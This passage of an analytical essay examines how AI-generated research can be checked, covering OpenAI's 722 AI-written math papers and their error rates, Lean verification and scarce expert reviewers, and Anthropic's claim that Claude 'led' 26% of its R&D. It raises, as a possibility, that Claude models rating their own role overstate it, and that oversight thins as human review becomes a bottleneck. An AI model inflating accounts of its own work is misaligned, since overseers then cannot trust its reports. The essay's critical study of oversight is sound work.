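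Three withdrawals out of 722 is about 0.4%. That figure counts only the problems found within one day, so, like YouTube's reinstatements, it doesn't measure the error rate. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will have errors, possibly serious ones.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* puts the number of problems posed at roughly 4,000. Failures matter because even a low rate of false proofs adds up over so many attempts. Suppose the model solved 335 problems and produced a convincing but false proof for 1% of the other 3,665. That would make 37 false results, or about 10% of the 372 it appeared to have solved. Lean should catch nearly all the false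 proofs among results that somebody has formalised, provided the formal statements are right.

Experts have been slow to work through the rest. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory and found seven that were relevant and only one that Lean had verified. A senior mathematician quoted in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Quality varies, though, and Infobae reports that another mathematician, Hector Pasten, found better citation of other people's work in the papers he looked at.

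Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified results first. That would have made good use of experts' time, because they would have needed to check only that each formal statement was the right one and that the result was worth knowing. For the unverified results, they also have to find the errors.

### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from a scale of how much of the work Claude does, on which "led" means that Claude directs the work but people still supervise it.

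Anthropic acknowledges that Claude models also made the ratings. If they tend to overstate their own role, the 26% is too high. But a consistent bias would not easily explain such a steep rise, and Anthropic could check for bias by having people rate a random sample of the same work.

Even if the 26% figure were accurate, it would measure how much work is delegated, not how much oversight is lost. A project led by Claude would count the same whether a researcher spent a week examining the result or approved it after reading the summary. To measure oversight, Anthropic would need to publish how much of this work people checked and how many planted errors they caught.

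The figure is still a reason to ask for those measurements, because human code review is already a constraint at Anthropic. The Next Web reports that the company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, by which speeding up one part of a process exposes the next slowest part. If Claude leads more work and people can review no more than before, the extra work must wait or go ahead with less review. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Some work may therefore be waiting for review, though other factors could also explain why the speedup isn't larger.

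### Few items and few qualified judges

There are far fewer research results than posts, but each takes much longer to judge. If 58% of OpenAI's manuscripts had no Lean proof, about 420 would need a full human check. At a week each, one person would need more than eight years to check them, compared with about two weeks for 10,000 moderation decisions. The work is also hard to share out. A platform can train a new moderator fairly quickly, but only the few people who understand operator algebras can check a paper on the subject, and they have their own research to do.

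Random sampling can help here too, but it gives a rougher answer. If experts checked 30 of the unverified manuscripts, chosen at random, and found no serious error, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of them all contained one. That would take 30 weeks of expert time. Buzzard's thirty manuscripts can't serve as such a sample because they came from a single field and he was assessing more than the proofs' correctness.

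A low error rate is also less reassuring in research than in moderation. A wrongly removed post mostly harms its author and the people who would have seen it, and restoring it usually fixes the problem. A false theorem can undermine every later result that depends on it, as OpenAI's sign error did on a small scale. Such errors could be more dangerous in alignment research under a plan described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, in which each generation of AI helps to align the next.

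On the other hand, research can usually wait. A platform has to decide quickly about a post that thousands of people may see within the hour, but little is lost if a theorem comes out six months later. In October, for example, OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in physics, but it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. According to Hindustan Times, the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Withholding the proof keeps other mathematicians from building on it if it is wrong, but it also means they can't help check it.
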